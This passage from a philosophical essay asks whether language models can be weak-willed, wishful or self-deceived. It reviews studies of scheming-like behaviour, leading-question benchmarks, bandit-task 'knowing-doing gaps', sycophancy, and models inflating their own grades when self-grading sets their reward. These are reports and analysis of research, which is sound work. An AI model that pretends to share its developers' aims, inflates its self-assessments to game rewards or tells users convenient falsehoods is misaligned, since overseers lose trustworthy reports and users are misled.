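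Tenenbaum's answer uses the principle of charity. He imagines a divorce lawyer who knows that she must not gossip about a famous client. She has good reasons not to and has resisted temptation many times. At a party she tells one of the client's stories, and she regrets it at once. If she had changed her mind, she would have abandoned a stable, well-founded judgement for reasons she knew were bad, then returned to it a moment later with no new evidence. This explanation is more complicated than akrasia and makes her at least as irrational, so it is more charitable to call her akratic. The argument depends on how stable her judgement was before and after she spoke.

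A model would have to meet the same conditions. Its statement would have to be an intentional act, which on most views requires something like a desire. It would also need a judgement about what it is best to do, not just a belief about the facts. A guide who knows that Paris is the capital of France but tells her group, as a joke, that it is London isn't akratic, because she sees nothing wrong with the joke. The model would also have to hold this judgement while making the statement. A correct answer in an earlier conversation doesn't show that it did, particularly if Chalmers is right that each conversation involves a different quasi-agent.

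### Leading questions

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, proposes that weakness of will may explain some behaviour that looks like scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Yang asked 11 models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered, and all of them said it was not. In earlier controlled tests, some of the same models had behaved in ways that resembled scheming. Yang takes this as a strong indication of akrasia. But a model can reject scheming in general and still allow exceptions, and some of the models listed a few, such as protecting a witness. The verdict and the behaviour also came from separate conversations. A model that schemed may therefore have judged at the time that scheming was justified in that case, which would not be akrasia.

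Yang's Akrasia Benchmark tests for smaller conflicts, using 132 questions about simple facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. For each question, the model first answers the plain version, then a reworded version, a version that follows about 250 tokens of unrelated text, and a version that tempts it to give a wrong answer. The temptation is a remark that many people say something else ("Many people say it's London"), a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts an "akratic slip" whenever a model answers the plain version correctly and one of the others incorrectly.

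The figures below show the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct for three small models from 2024. The ranges cover four ways of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities.

| | Reworded | Any temptation | "Many people say" | Wrong option | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.70–0.80 |
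| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.90–0.91 |

The unrelated text made almost no difference either, and 98 to 100 percent of answers stayed correct. So something about the tempting versions, rather than chance variation, caused the models' errors.

However, the models may have been confused by the questions rather than weak-willed. The remark about what many people say is the closest the benchmark comes to social pressure, and it had almost no effect on these three models. Nearly all the errors came from the other two versions, which change the form of the question. People also find questions like "It's not Paris, is it?" confusing, because "no" can mean either that it isn't Paris or that the speaker is wrong to doubt it.

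Even where a model did give in to a suggestion, it may have been suggestible rather than weak-willed. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness how fast the red car was going, and the witness, who saw a blue car, starts calling it red. She isn't weak-willed unless she thinks, as she speaks, that she ought to say "blue". Nothing in the benchmark shows that a model has such a thought when it answers incorrectly. Yang also describes the slips as involuntary, which would rule out akrasia in Davidson's sense, since an akratic act has to be intentional.

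Aristotle's account might fit these slips better. He held that an akratic person may have the relevant knowledge without using it. For example, a man might know that dry food is good for everyone but fail to apply this to the food in front of him. A model is in a similar position if its weights store the capital of France but it doesn't use that information when given an awkward question. It would not be akratic by Davidson's definition, because it would have no opposing judgement at the time.

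Yang calls the measure coarse and far too simple, and the benchmark preliminary. A more demanding version could ask a model to state which answer it ought to give and then answer, all in the same reply. If the model wrote that it should say "Paris" and then said "London", suggestibility would be a less convincing explanation.

### Working out the best move and making another

*Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a reason to expect AI systems to develop something closer to real akrasia. According to this essay, training might first produce simple reflexes and only later a part that plans ahead. The reflexes would work better at first, so the system would learn to rely on them, and they might sometimes control its behaviour even after the planning part had become the better guide. This is speculation, but Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report a result in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*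 that seems to match it.

They gave models a game in which a player faces several coloured buttons and has 50 presses. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the button that has paid best so far is tempting, but an untried button might be better. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", deals with this by giving each button the value

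average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number for that button. The player presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. For an untried button *n* is 0 and the bonus is infinite, so the algorithm tries every button before settling on a favourite.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and choose accordingly. Over 64 games, 87 percent of the model's workings were correct, meaning that they gave the highest value to the right button. Even when its working was correct, the model chose the button that the algorithm recommended only 21 percent of the time. It made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58 percent of the time. They call this a "knowing-doing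 gap". (Elsewhere they give 89 percent for correct working and 64 percent for greedy choices, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

This is better evidence of akrasia than wrong answers to leading questions. The model calculates and chooses in the same reply, so the two are as close in time as its outputs can be. The model has also reasoned about what to do, which Aristotle, on Berkich's reading, required for akrasia, although Davidson did not. The greedy button is also at least something like a temptation, because it offers a familiar reward now but leads to a smaller total later.

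However, a model can calculate correctly and still misjudge which action is best. In an example from Schmied and colleagues, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that the other buttons had infinite values because it had never tried them. It then stated that green had the highest value and pressed green, explaining that green's value was high enough to justify another try. So the model did what it said was best, but it had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own calculation.

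Davidson's akratic person could also be said to draw a bad conclusion from good grounds, but the man on the tram still judges that his reasons as a whole favour staying. The model never writes that its reasons as a whole favour an untried button. It mentions the infinite values and then argues for pressing green again anyway. Researchers looking for akrasia in these games would have to count the replies in which the model names one button as the best choice and presses another.

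Two further results suggest other explanations. When the model had to try every button once at the start, its performance came close to the algorithm's, so it may have had a specific difficulty with exploring rather than a general difficulty in acting on its conclusions. When one button filled most of the record of past presses, the smallest version of Gemma 2 nearly always pressed that button again, even if another had given higher rewards. This looks like copying, which is hard to see as an intentional act against a better judgement.

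### Believing what one judges unjustified

Acting against one's judgement doesn't always lead to a worse result. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn seems to think he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but lets him escape. Some philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, think such acts can be more rational than following one's judgement, though Tenenbaum doubts that Huck ever judges, all things considered, that he should turn Jim in. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) makes a similar claim about belief, arguing that an AI agent may do better by keeping some conclusions it judges to be unjustified.

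Agolli's example is an agent that examines a software library for security flaws. It correctly reasons from the source code that an attacker could exploit one of the functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any particular mistake. The warning is wrong, but the agent cannot know this. The part of the agent that judges its own reasoning, which he calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is unsafe. The agent is epistemically akratic because it believes something that it also believes its evidence does not justify.

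The source code is first-order evidence about whether the function is unsafe, while the warning is higher-order evidence about whether the agent reasoned well. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe when the two conflict. On defeat views, the warning removes the code's justification for the belief, so the agent should give the belief up. On the right-reason view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, it is never rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should reject the mistaken judgement against its belief and keep the belief. On level-splitting views, the code can justify the belief while the warning justifies the judgement against it, so the agent can rationally hold both.

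Defenders of defeat views have a strong argument against letting an agent believe both that the function is unsafe and that the agent's own evidence doesn't support this. Such an agent could conclude that its evidence must be misleading. It could then dismiss any warning about its reliability by appealing to the conclusions that the warning called into question.

A developer might try to avoid the dispute by programming the agent to withdraw any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, a rule Agolli calls the veto. The best argument for the veto is practical. An agent that can't tell good warnings from misleading ones must either follow them all or ignore them all, and if most are right, it does better to follow them. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio uses similar reasoning to criticise people who keep their beliefs despite credible warnings. She thinks it isn't normally feasible for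 people to resist only the misleading warnings, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to detect.

Agolli replies that an AI agent might manage this. An internal signal could influence which conclusions the agent keeps, even if the process that judges those conclusions has no access to the signal. The agent as a whole would then be sensitive to mistakes that its self-assessment missed.

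### A thousand warnings

Agolli uses an invented example to show how useful such a signal could be. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. The warnings are right 90 percent of the time, so 900 of the conclusions rest on bad reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps, and scores nothing for any it gives up.

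An agent that defers to every warning keeps nothing and scores 0, while one that ignores every warning keeps 100 sound conclusions and 900 unsound ones, and scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose an internal signal is present for 95 percent of the sound conclusions and 5 percent of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps only the conclusions with this signal keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, and scores 95 − 45 = +50.

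Following the signal beats deferring whenever the points it gains exceed the points it loses. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are sound, *a* the chance that the signal is present for a sound conclusion, and *b* the chance that it is present for an unsound one. With equal gains and losses, the condition is

π*a* > (1 − π)*b*, or *a*/*b* > (1 − π)/π.

Here the signal is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for a sound conclusion as for an unsound one, which exceeds the required 0.9/0.1 = 9. A weaker signal, present for 80 percent of sound conclusions and 10 percent of unsound ones, would be only 8 times as likely, so the agent would do better to defer.

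So far the self-assessment has used only the warnings. Agolli next gives it information that the process that keeps conclusions doesn't use, such as the result of a fallible check of the reasoning. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the conclusion is more likely than not to be sound, given the information it has.

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
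| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The agent is akratic about 101 conclusions, which it keeps even though its self-assessment rejects them. Of these, 57 are sound and 44 are not. If a veto forced the agent to give up all 101, its score would fall from 50 to 37.

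The self-assessment is nevertheless right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, since it approves 40 sound ones and rejects 880 unsound ones. But the veto changes the outcome only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion, which it does only when the signal suggests that the conclusion is sound. The disputed cases therefore include a large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. A developer can't tell from the 92 percent accuracy alone whether to let the self-assessment overrule the agent.

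The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose that the agent can determine with certainty whether a conclusion is sound before reporting it, that each check deducts 0.2 points, and that reports are scored in the same way. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the agent approves in its self-assessment, checking would reduce the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions and treats its disapproval as a reason to check them. Agolli proposes as a general principle that an agent should scrutinize a conclusion it assesses negatively, but should be forced to withdraw it only if there is evidence that doing so improves results in the disputed cases.

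He contrasts this agent with one that audits accounts and concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although the numbers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rates this conclusion as unsupported, but it keeps believing it. The auditing agent should give up its belief, while the security agent needs a better-informed self-assessment, and nobody could tell from the conflict alone which repair to make. Training an agent to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree doesn't solve this, because the agent could learn to approve whatever it concludes, much as some models inflate their own grades.

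The example shows that a better-informed process can leave an agent with a belief it judges unjustified, but not that akrasia is rational. The disputed conclusions are only 56 percent likely to be sound, and Agolli accepts that this may not be enough to justify outright belief. An agent that treated them only as promising leads would follow the same policy without being akratic.

### One agent or two processes?

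The table describes two processes that give different outputs. To call this epistemic akrasia, we also need a reason to think that both outputs express beliefs of the same agent. Agolli accepts that contradictory answers to two different prompts are not enough. He requires that the agent use its conclusion as a premise in further reasoning and action, and that its negative judgement affect how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for checks.

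He also proposes a test based on double dissociation, a method from neuropsychology. Researchers would first change the internal signal while keeping the warning the same. This should change which conclusions the agent keeps, but not its self-assessment. They would then change the evaluator's record while keeping the signal strong, which should change the agent's self-assessment but not the conclusions it keeps.

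A positive result would be good evidence that there are two states with separate causes, rather than a single opinion expressed inconsistently. It would be weaker evidence that both states belong to one agent. Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to show that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, and two colleagues who disagree would pass the same test. The evidence that the states belong to one agent has to come from the requirement that both guide the agent's continuing work. Agolli says that his advice to developers would stand even if the conflict were between two processes. In that case, however, the system would not be akratic in the strict sense.

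### Evidence from confidence

No one has run this test. Agolli argues that real models might have the structure he describes. He relies partly on Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes detect a model's errors better than the model's own verdicts do, and partly on two studies of confidence by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues.

In the earlier study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave each model the answer and supposed accuracy of a second, fictitious model, and let it answer again. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Most of their results concern Gemma 3 12B, which changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't.

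When the first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, confidence made a sharp difference. The model usually switched if its confidence was below a threshold, and usually kept its answer if its confidence was above it. The threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60 percent and 0.96 for one with 70 percent. These thresholds are far too high. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is only guessing and should change nobody's mind. If a model with a confidence of 0.8 hears the opposite answer from an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, its confidence should fall to

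(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence about two and a half times as far as it should have.

This supports Agolli's claim that an internal signal can affect which answers a model keeps when challenged. But it suggests that the usual fault of such models is giving in too easily, whereas his agent persists despite a warning.

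The later study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), looked at when models decline to answer. The researchers first measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option. The models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the activations directly. Pushing them in the direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less often, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more often. Confidence is therefore part of what causes a model to answer or abstain.

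Another result from this study is harder to fit into Agolli's account. The researchers separately showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities. Both measures also seemed to capture only part of a richer internal state. A model's self-assessment may therefore draw on some of the information that guides its behaviour, whereas Agolli's definition requires that the relevant signal be unavailable to self-assessment. The evidence is mixed, however, because a study by Wang and colleagues, which Agolli cites, found that stated confidence does not guide abstention.

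Partial access wouldn't defeat his argument against the veto. He shows that always deferring to the self-assessment is safe, whatever the gains and losses, only if the other process adds no information to the self-assessment. If the spoken ratings omit some of the information in the token probabilities, this condition may well fail.

Agolli acknowledges that these studies measure whether answers are correct, while his argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. These can differ, since a model can reason badly and still be right by luck, or be wrong because it reasoned well from misleading information. He says that no study has measured a signal of soundness, or shown that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. He concludes that the findings make his kind of agent worth considering but do not show that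 any current system is one.

### Is the model in the knuckle case akratic?

The knuckle case as described doesn't meet Davidson's definition. The probe suggests that the model represents the claim about arthritis as false, but it doesn't show what the model judges it best to say. A model that has learned to please its users might judge it best to agree, and it would then be acting on its judgement when it gives the false answer. If it also intends to say what it believes is false, it is lying, but a liar who does what she thinks best isn't weak-willed. The truthful answer in the first conversation doesn't show what the model judged best when it gave the false one, because it came at another time and was given to a user who had not mentioned her doctor.

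Different evidence could make the case stronger. Suppose that in the second conversation the model wrote in its reasoning trace that it would be best to correct the user gently, but then told her that her doctor was right. Suppose also that it said straight afterwards, with no new evidence, that it should have corrected her. The model would then resemble Tenenbaum's lawyer. Researchers would still have to show that the trace reflected a judgement the model really used, and that its agreement was an intentional act and not a trained reflex.

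The case doesn't meet the definition of epistemic akrasia either. The model would have to believe both that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and that its evidence doesn't justify this belief. The probe result is evidence against the first belief, and nothing in the model's output expresses the second. Agolli excludes models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects, because they have given up the belief needed for a conflict.

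A variant in which the model kept its first answer would come closer to akrasia. Suppose the user doesn't mention her doctor, and warns the model that its reasoning about medical questions is usually defective. If the model agreed that it wasn't justified in believing that cracking is harmless, but kept relying on that belief when advising her, it might be epistemically akratic. The akrasia would then concern a true belief and wouldn't involve the falsehood about arthritis.

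## Wishful thinking and self-deception

Wishful thinking is believing something because you want it to be true. It would explain the knuckle case if the model wanted the user's doctor to be right and so came to believe that cracking causes arthritis. Unlike an epistemically akratic person, a wishful thinker doesn't have to see that her evidence is against her. But a desire must have produced her belief, so a model that merely says what somebody would like to hear is not thinking wishfully.

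### A cause that is not a reason

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), Davidson describes a young man who believes he has shapely calves because he wishes he had them. The belief pleases him, so he has a reason to want it. Seeing his calves in a mirror would have both caused the belief and supported it, but the wish only causes it. Davidson calls the wish a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes, and he finds the same pattern in akrasia.

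Davidson calls a belief irrational only if its cause is mental. If a blow to the head had given the young man his belief, Davidson would call it non-rational instead. One person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. Suppose a man grows a beautiful flower to lure his neighbour into his garden, and she comes in because she wants to see it. His wish to lure her in caused her desire to see the flower, but it wasn't her reason for wanting to. Davidson thinks something similar can happen within one person, which is why he divides the mind into parts.

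On this analysis, a system thinks wishfully that *p* if:

- it wants *p* to be true;
- it believes *p*;
- the desire causes the belief;
- the desire is not a reason for thinking that *p* is true.

The last condition matters because a desire can be evidence. An athlete who badly wants to win will train harder, so she can reasonably count her determination as a sign that she will win. She is thinking wishfully only if her desire raises her confidence more than this evidence warrants, or raises it without any such reasoning. A wishful belief can also be true, since the young man may have shapely calves.

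### Davidson and Mele on self-deception

Self-deception seems to involve more than wishful thinking. Sullivan-Bissett gives the example of Katie, who believes her wife is faithful. Her wife comes home late, takes phone calls in the middle of the night and has lost interest in their intimate life, but she still sometimes says she loves Katie, and Katie relies on that.

In *Deception and Division* (1986), Davidson argued that a person in Katie's position deceives herself only if she does something to bring her belief about. Applied to her, his conditions are:

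- she has evidence that leads her to think an affair more likely than not;
- this thought motivates her to do something with the intention of coming to believe the opposite;
- what she does causes her to believe that her wife is faithful;
- the unwelcome thought remains alongside the new belief, and may even sustain it.

She only has to deliberately turn her attention from the phone calls to the expressions of love. The resulting belief need not be pleasant. Davidson noted that a jealous person may work at finding evidence for what he least wants to be true.

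The philosopher Alfred Mele rejects the intention and the lasting unwelcome thought. It is hard to see how Katie could carry out a plan to fool herself if she knew about the plan, and Mele thinks that most self-deceived people have no such plan. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he proposed conditions that are together enough for self-deception, though he did not claim that every case must meet them all:

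- the belief is false;
- the person treats evidence that bears on it in a way that her desires or emotions bias;
- this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way;
- the evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes a smoker who could meet these conditions. Faced with evidence that smoking is dangerous, he finds fault with the studies or thinks of his grandmother, who is 90 and smokes constantly. He can do either while sincerely trying to work out what is true.

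Mele explains part of this bias by the costs of error. Suppose that Katie would find it four times as bad to believe wrongly in an affair as to believe wrongly in her wife's fidelity. If she implicitly tries to keep the expected cost down, and *q* is the probability of an affair, she will accept that there is one only when

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 4, which means *q* > 0.8.

Even if her evidence made the probability of an affair 0.7, she would still believe that her wife is faithful. She would not have to intend to deceive herself.

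A defender of Davidson can point out that self-deceived people often seem to know what to avoid. If Katie never opens the phone bill, she presumably has some idea of what is in it. Mele can reply that a suspicion would be enough to keep her from opening it. José Luis Bermúdez also objected to Mele that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so a desire alone doesn't explain why bias sets in where it does. Mele can answer this in part by saying that bias also depends on the consequences of error, since wrongly believing that one has won the lottery could be expensive.

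Davidson's account is much harder for a model to satisfy than Mele's. Researchers would have to find two opposed beliefs and an intentional act that leads from one to the other. Mele's account requires a single false belief, a desire, and evidence that the desire affected how the model handled its information. Researchers could test for that effect by changing the desire while keeping the information the same.

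### Where a convenient falsehood comes from

When a model states a falsehood that would suit someone, its own goal may have biased its conclusion, as in wishful thinking. But it could produce the same words because it is following the user's wishes or reproducing the way hopeful people write.

Each explanation implies that different things should change the model's answer. A model that follows the user's wishes should reverse its answer for a user who hopes for the opposite. A model that copies hopeful writing should change its answer with the character it is playing or the tone of the prompt, even when nothing is at stake. If the bias comes from a goal of the model's own, it should stay consistent with that goal across users and characters, and the model should rely on the biased conclusion in its other work.

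### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave language models an incentive to grade themselves generously, like the incentive teachers have when their bonus depends on the marks they give their own pupils. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of earning it. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own pleasure centres through electrodes in their brains.

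Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news stories in a sentence. In a control condition, an external score set the reward. In an "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts to ask for a grade, so any difference between the two conditions should come from the reward.

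They first proved that inflating the grade is the best policy whenever the model can do it freely. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. A model that gives itself full marks earns, on average, at least 1 − *r* more in the current round than it would through honest work. If honest summaries earn 0.2, for example, the advantage is 0.8 per round. Honest work can't make up for this later, because a model that gives itself full marks in every future round already gets the highest possible future reward.

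The models learned much as the proof predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition, but it was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 with self-grading. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it got 75 percent of the sums right.

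The figure of 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because Africa and Ting scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. A model that gave a decent summary 0.7 might have been grading fairly by another standard. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence that the reward mattered, although part of that difference may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

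None of this shows that the models believed their grades. Training rewarded a high grade whether or not the model believed it, much as an employee who sets her own bonus by ticking "excellent" doesn't need to think her work is excellent. Researchers could test for belief by using a format that never appeared in training and asking the model to choose between its own summary and a better one for a reader who will use the one it picks. A model that believed in its own work should choose its own summary, while one that had only learned to write high grades would have less reason to.

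### Learning more from good news

An earlier result looked more like optimism. In 2024 Johannes Schubert and colleagues had language models play simple games from psychology, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the payoffs. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones.

A standard model of learning shows why this would produce rosy estimates. After each payoff *r*, the player changes her estimate *V* of an option's value to

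*V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where α is her learning rate. Suppose that an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that α is 0.3 after good news but 0.1 after bad news. Her estimate will then hover around 0.75 instead of the true average of 0.5. At 0.75, a win raises it by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the two cancel out. (These learning rates are illustrative.)

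In Schubert and colleagues' experiments, the pattern reversed when the models learned what an option they hadn't chosen would have paid, and disappeared when the task didn't present them as making the choices. So the models gave more weight to news that their choices had been good, as someone who wanted to have chosen well might. But Schubert and colleagues also trained idealised agents to earn as much as possible in such tasks, and these learned in a similar way. The asymmetry therefore doesn't require a wish, and may be a useful strategy or a habit of learning that a model picks up in training. The models tested are also old. Later researchers have tested more directly whether a model's estimates lean towards outcomes that would be good, and have mostly found that this depends on the role the model is playing.

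### Can a reward stand in for a wish?

A system without desires can't think wishfully, but someone might argue that models have something close enough to desires, since training rewards them for certain outputs. If a high reward made a model overrate its summaries, the reward would have caused a false conclusion without being a reason to believe it.

But the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, not a state of the model. By Davidson's standard, a bias that came straight from such adjustments would be like the belief caused by a blow to the head. Human overconfidence is a closer comparison. Even if natural selection made people overconfident because confident people had more children, a man who overrates his driving is thinking wishfully only if his own desire to be a good driver affects his judgement.

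Training could still give a model a goal that acts as a wish. A model that had learned to seek high grades might look for whatever raises them in unfamiliar tasks, and might give less attention to flaws in its work that would lower its grade. Researchers could test this by changing the goal after training. They could tell the model that low grades now help it, or that someone else wrote the summary it is assessing, and see whether its assessment of the same text changes. If it still gave high grades, that would look like a habit. If its assessment followed the goal, researchers would still have to check that it wasn't just reporting whichever grade served that goal.

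On Chalmers's approach, a model that behaved as though it had such a goal could at least engage in quasi-wishful thinking, whether or not it had real desires.

### When the wish is the user's

Sycophancy is easier to demonstrate because researchers control what the user says. In Liang and colleagues' imaginary shop, rewarding customer satisfaction made a small Llama model far more likely to claim that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The customer's wish shaped the claim, but this didn't require the model to want the product to have the feature or to believe that it did.

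The user's opinion may itself be evidence, which complicates most tests of agreement. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, partly addressed this by varying both the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence that challenged a model's position. She tested four models on 12 health science claims that ranged in how well established they were. Her measure, "Trust Elasticity", describes how readily a model changes its position in response to conflicting evidence, much as price elasticity describes how strongly demand responds to price. It differed substantially between models, but was close to zero for all four when the claim was clearly false.

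This is some evidence that models don't simply adopt whatever a source tells them. It doesn't conflict with Sokol and colleagues' finding that models eventually abandoned obvious truths, since the conversations in that study were long and the opponent adapted to each answer. Lerman's test also doesn't measure sycophancy in the strict sense, because a source that offers evidence doesn't necessarily want the model to agree.

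In a cleaner test, the user would express a hope but no opinion. One user might say, "I hope cracking your knuckles does cause arthritis, because I have a bet with my brother," and another might hope that it doesn't. Neither hope is evidence about joints, so if the model's answers changed to match the hopes, the users' wishes would be affecting what it says.

Even then, the model might have come to believe what it said. A junior employee can come to believe in her manager's plan because disagreeing with him is uncomfortable. If she doesn't care whether the plan is good, this isn't wishful thinking in the sense defined here. It could still be self-deception on Mele's account, which doesn't require the biasing desire to be a desire that the belief be true. A model that wanted to please its users could be in the same position if that desire changed its belief and not just its answer.

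### Hopeful fans and partisan lawyers

Models are trained on a great deal of wishful writing, so they might imitate it without wishing for anything. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for wishful thinking in four models. They told each model that simulations gave an outcome a certain probability, such as 50 percent, and then asked how likely the outcome was. The outcome could be a ball drawn from an urn, the course of a hurricane, or the result of a match in American football or quidditch, the game in the Harry Potter books. They varied how good or bad the outcome would be, and whether the model answered as itself or as a character.

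The models kept to the stated probability of 50 percent when they had no character to play. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a character in the football scenario, it assigned an average probability of 66.5 percent to a highly desirable result and 40 percent to a highly undesirable one. DeepSeek V3 gave similar estimates in the quidditch scenario, at 62.5 and 33 percent. No model showed the bias in the urn scenario, although people do show it in abstract games of chance.

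In a second experiment, which used only the urn and added six models, Yongsatianchot and Marsella told the models to consider human biases and said that the character felt very hopeful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates then averaged 61.5 percent for the desirable outcome and 38.5 percent for the undesirable one, and two versions of Claude also showed the bias. But Gemini and two other models also raised their estimates when the character had nothing to gain or lose, and some of their answers mentioned feeling optimistic. Wishful thinking can't explain those higher estimates, because the character had no reason to prefer either outcome. The models seem to have written what a hopeful person would say. Each average came from only ten answers, and the researchers did not test how much the exact wording mattered.

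In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarise 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, as a lawyer for one side, or with no role. Another model rated o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10 by comparing them with neutral summaries from a law blog. Summaries written as a judge averaged about 6.5, and those written as a defence lawyer or as a lawyer in a private dispute averaged about half a point higher. Cho and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning.

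The models may have shown this bias only because they were following instructions. In the role of defence lawyer, they were instructed to give arguments that support the client, which a lawyer can do without believing them. The direction of the bias was also less clear than its size. In criminal cases, the facts chosen for summaries with no assigned role favoured the defence at least as much as those chosen for summaries written for the defence. Three people with Swiss legal training judged that the defence summaries favoured the defence, but they checked only ten cases.

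If models had completely absorbed human wishfulness, they should show it even when they aren't given a role. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion. In one of these studies, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position on an energy law. Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same for the models. They used a correlation that is 1 if the conditions fall in the same order for models as for people, and −1 if the order is reversed.

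Models often declined to give an opinion, so only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons had enough answers. Three of these showed a statistically significant positive correlation. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, but the same model's correlation was −0.26 in another study. The models therefore did not reliably reproduce the human pattern, which is evidence against automatic copying. It is little evidence about any wishes a model might have, because a model that belongs to no party has no obvious reason to want one to be right.

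### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Studies have found that someone who agrees to write an essay against her own view often moves towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if she thinks she chose to write it. On one common explanation, her opinion changes because she wants to see herself as consistent, which would make the change related to wishful thinking.

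Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then to rate him on four questions. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true view. In half of the 900 runs of their main experiment, they told the model it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they assigned the essay.

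The model's average ratings were higher after positive essays than after negative ones, by 2.32 standard deviations when it had supposedly chosen which to write and by 1.76 when it had no choice. Harvard Gazette reports that the rating for overall leadership alone was 1.5 points higher after a freely chosen positive essay than after a negative one. Lehr and colleagues accept that a positive essay in a conversation may make positive text more likely to follow, which would explain why the ratings differed even without a choice. But they argue that this can't explain the effect of choice. They also had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the effect of choice.

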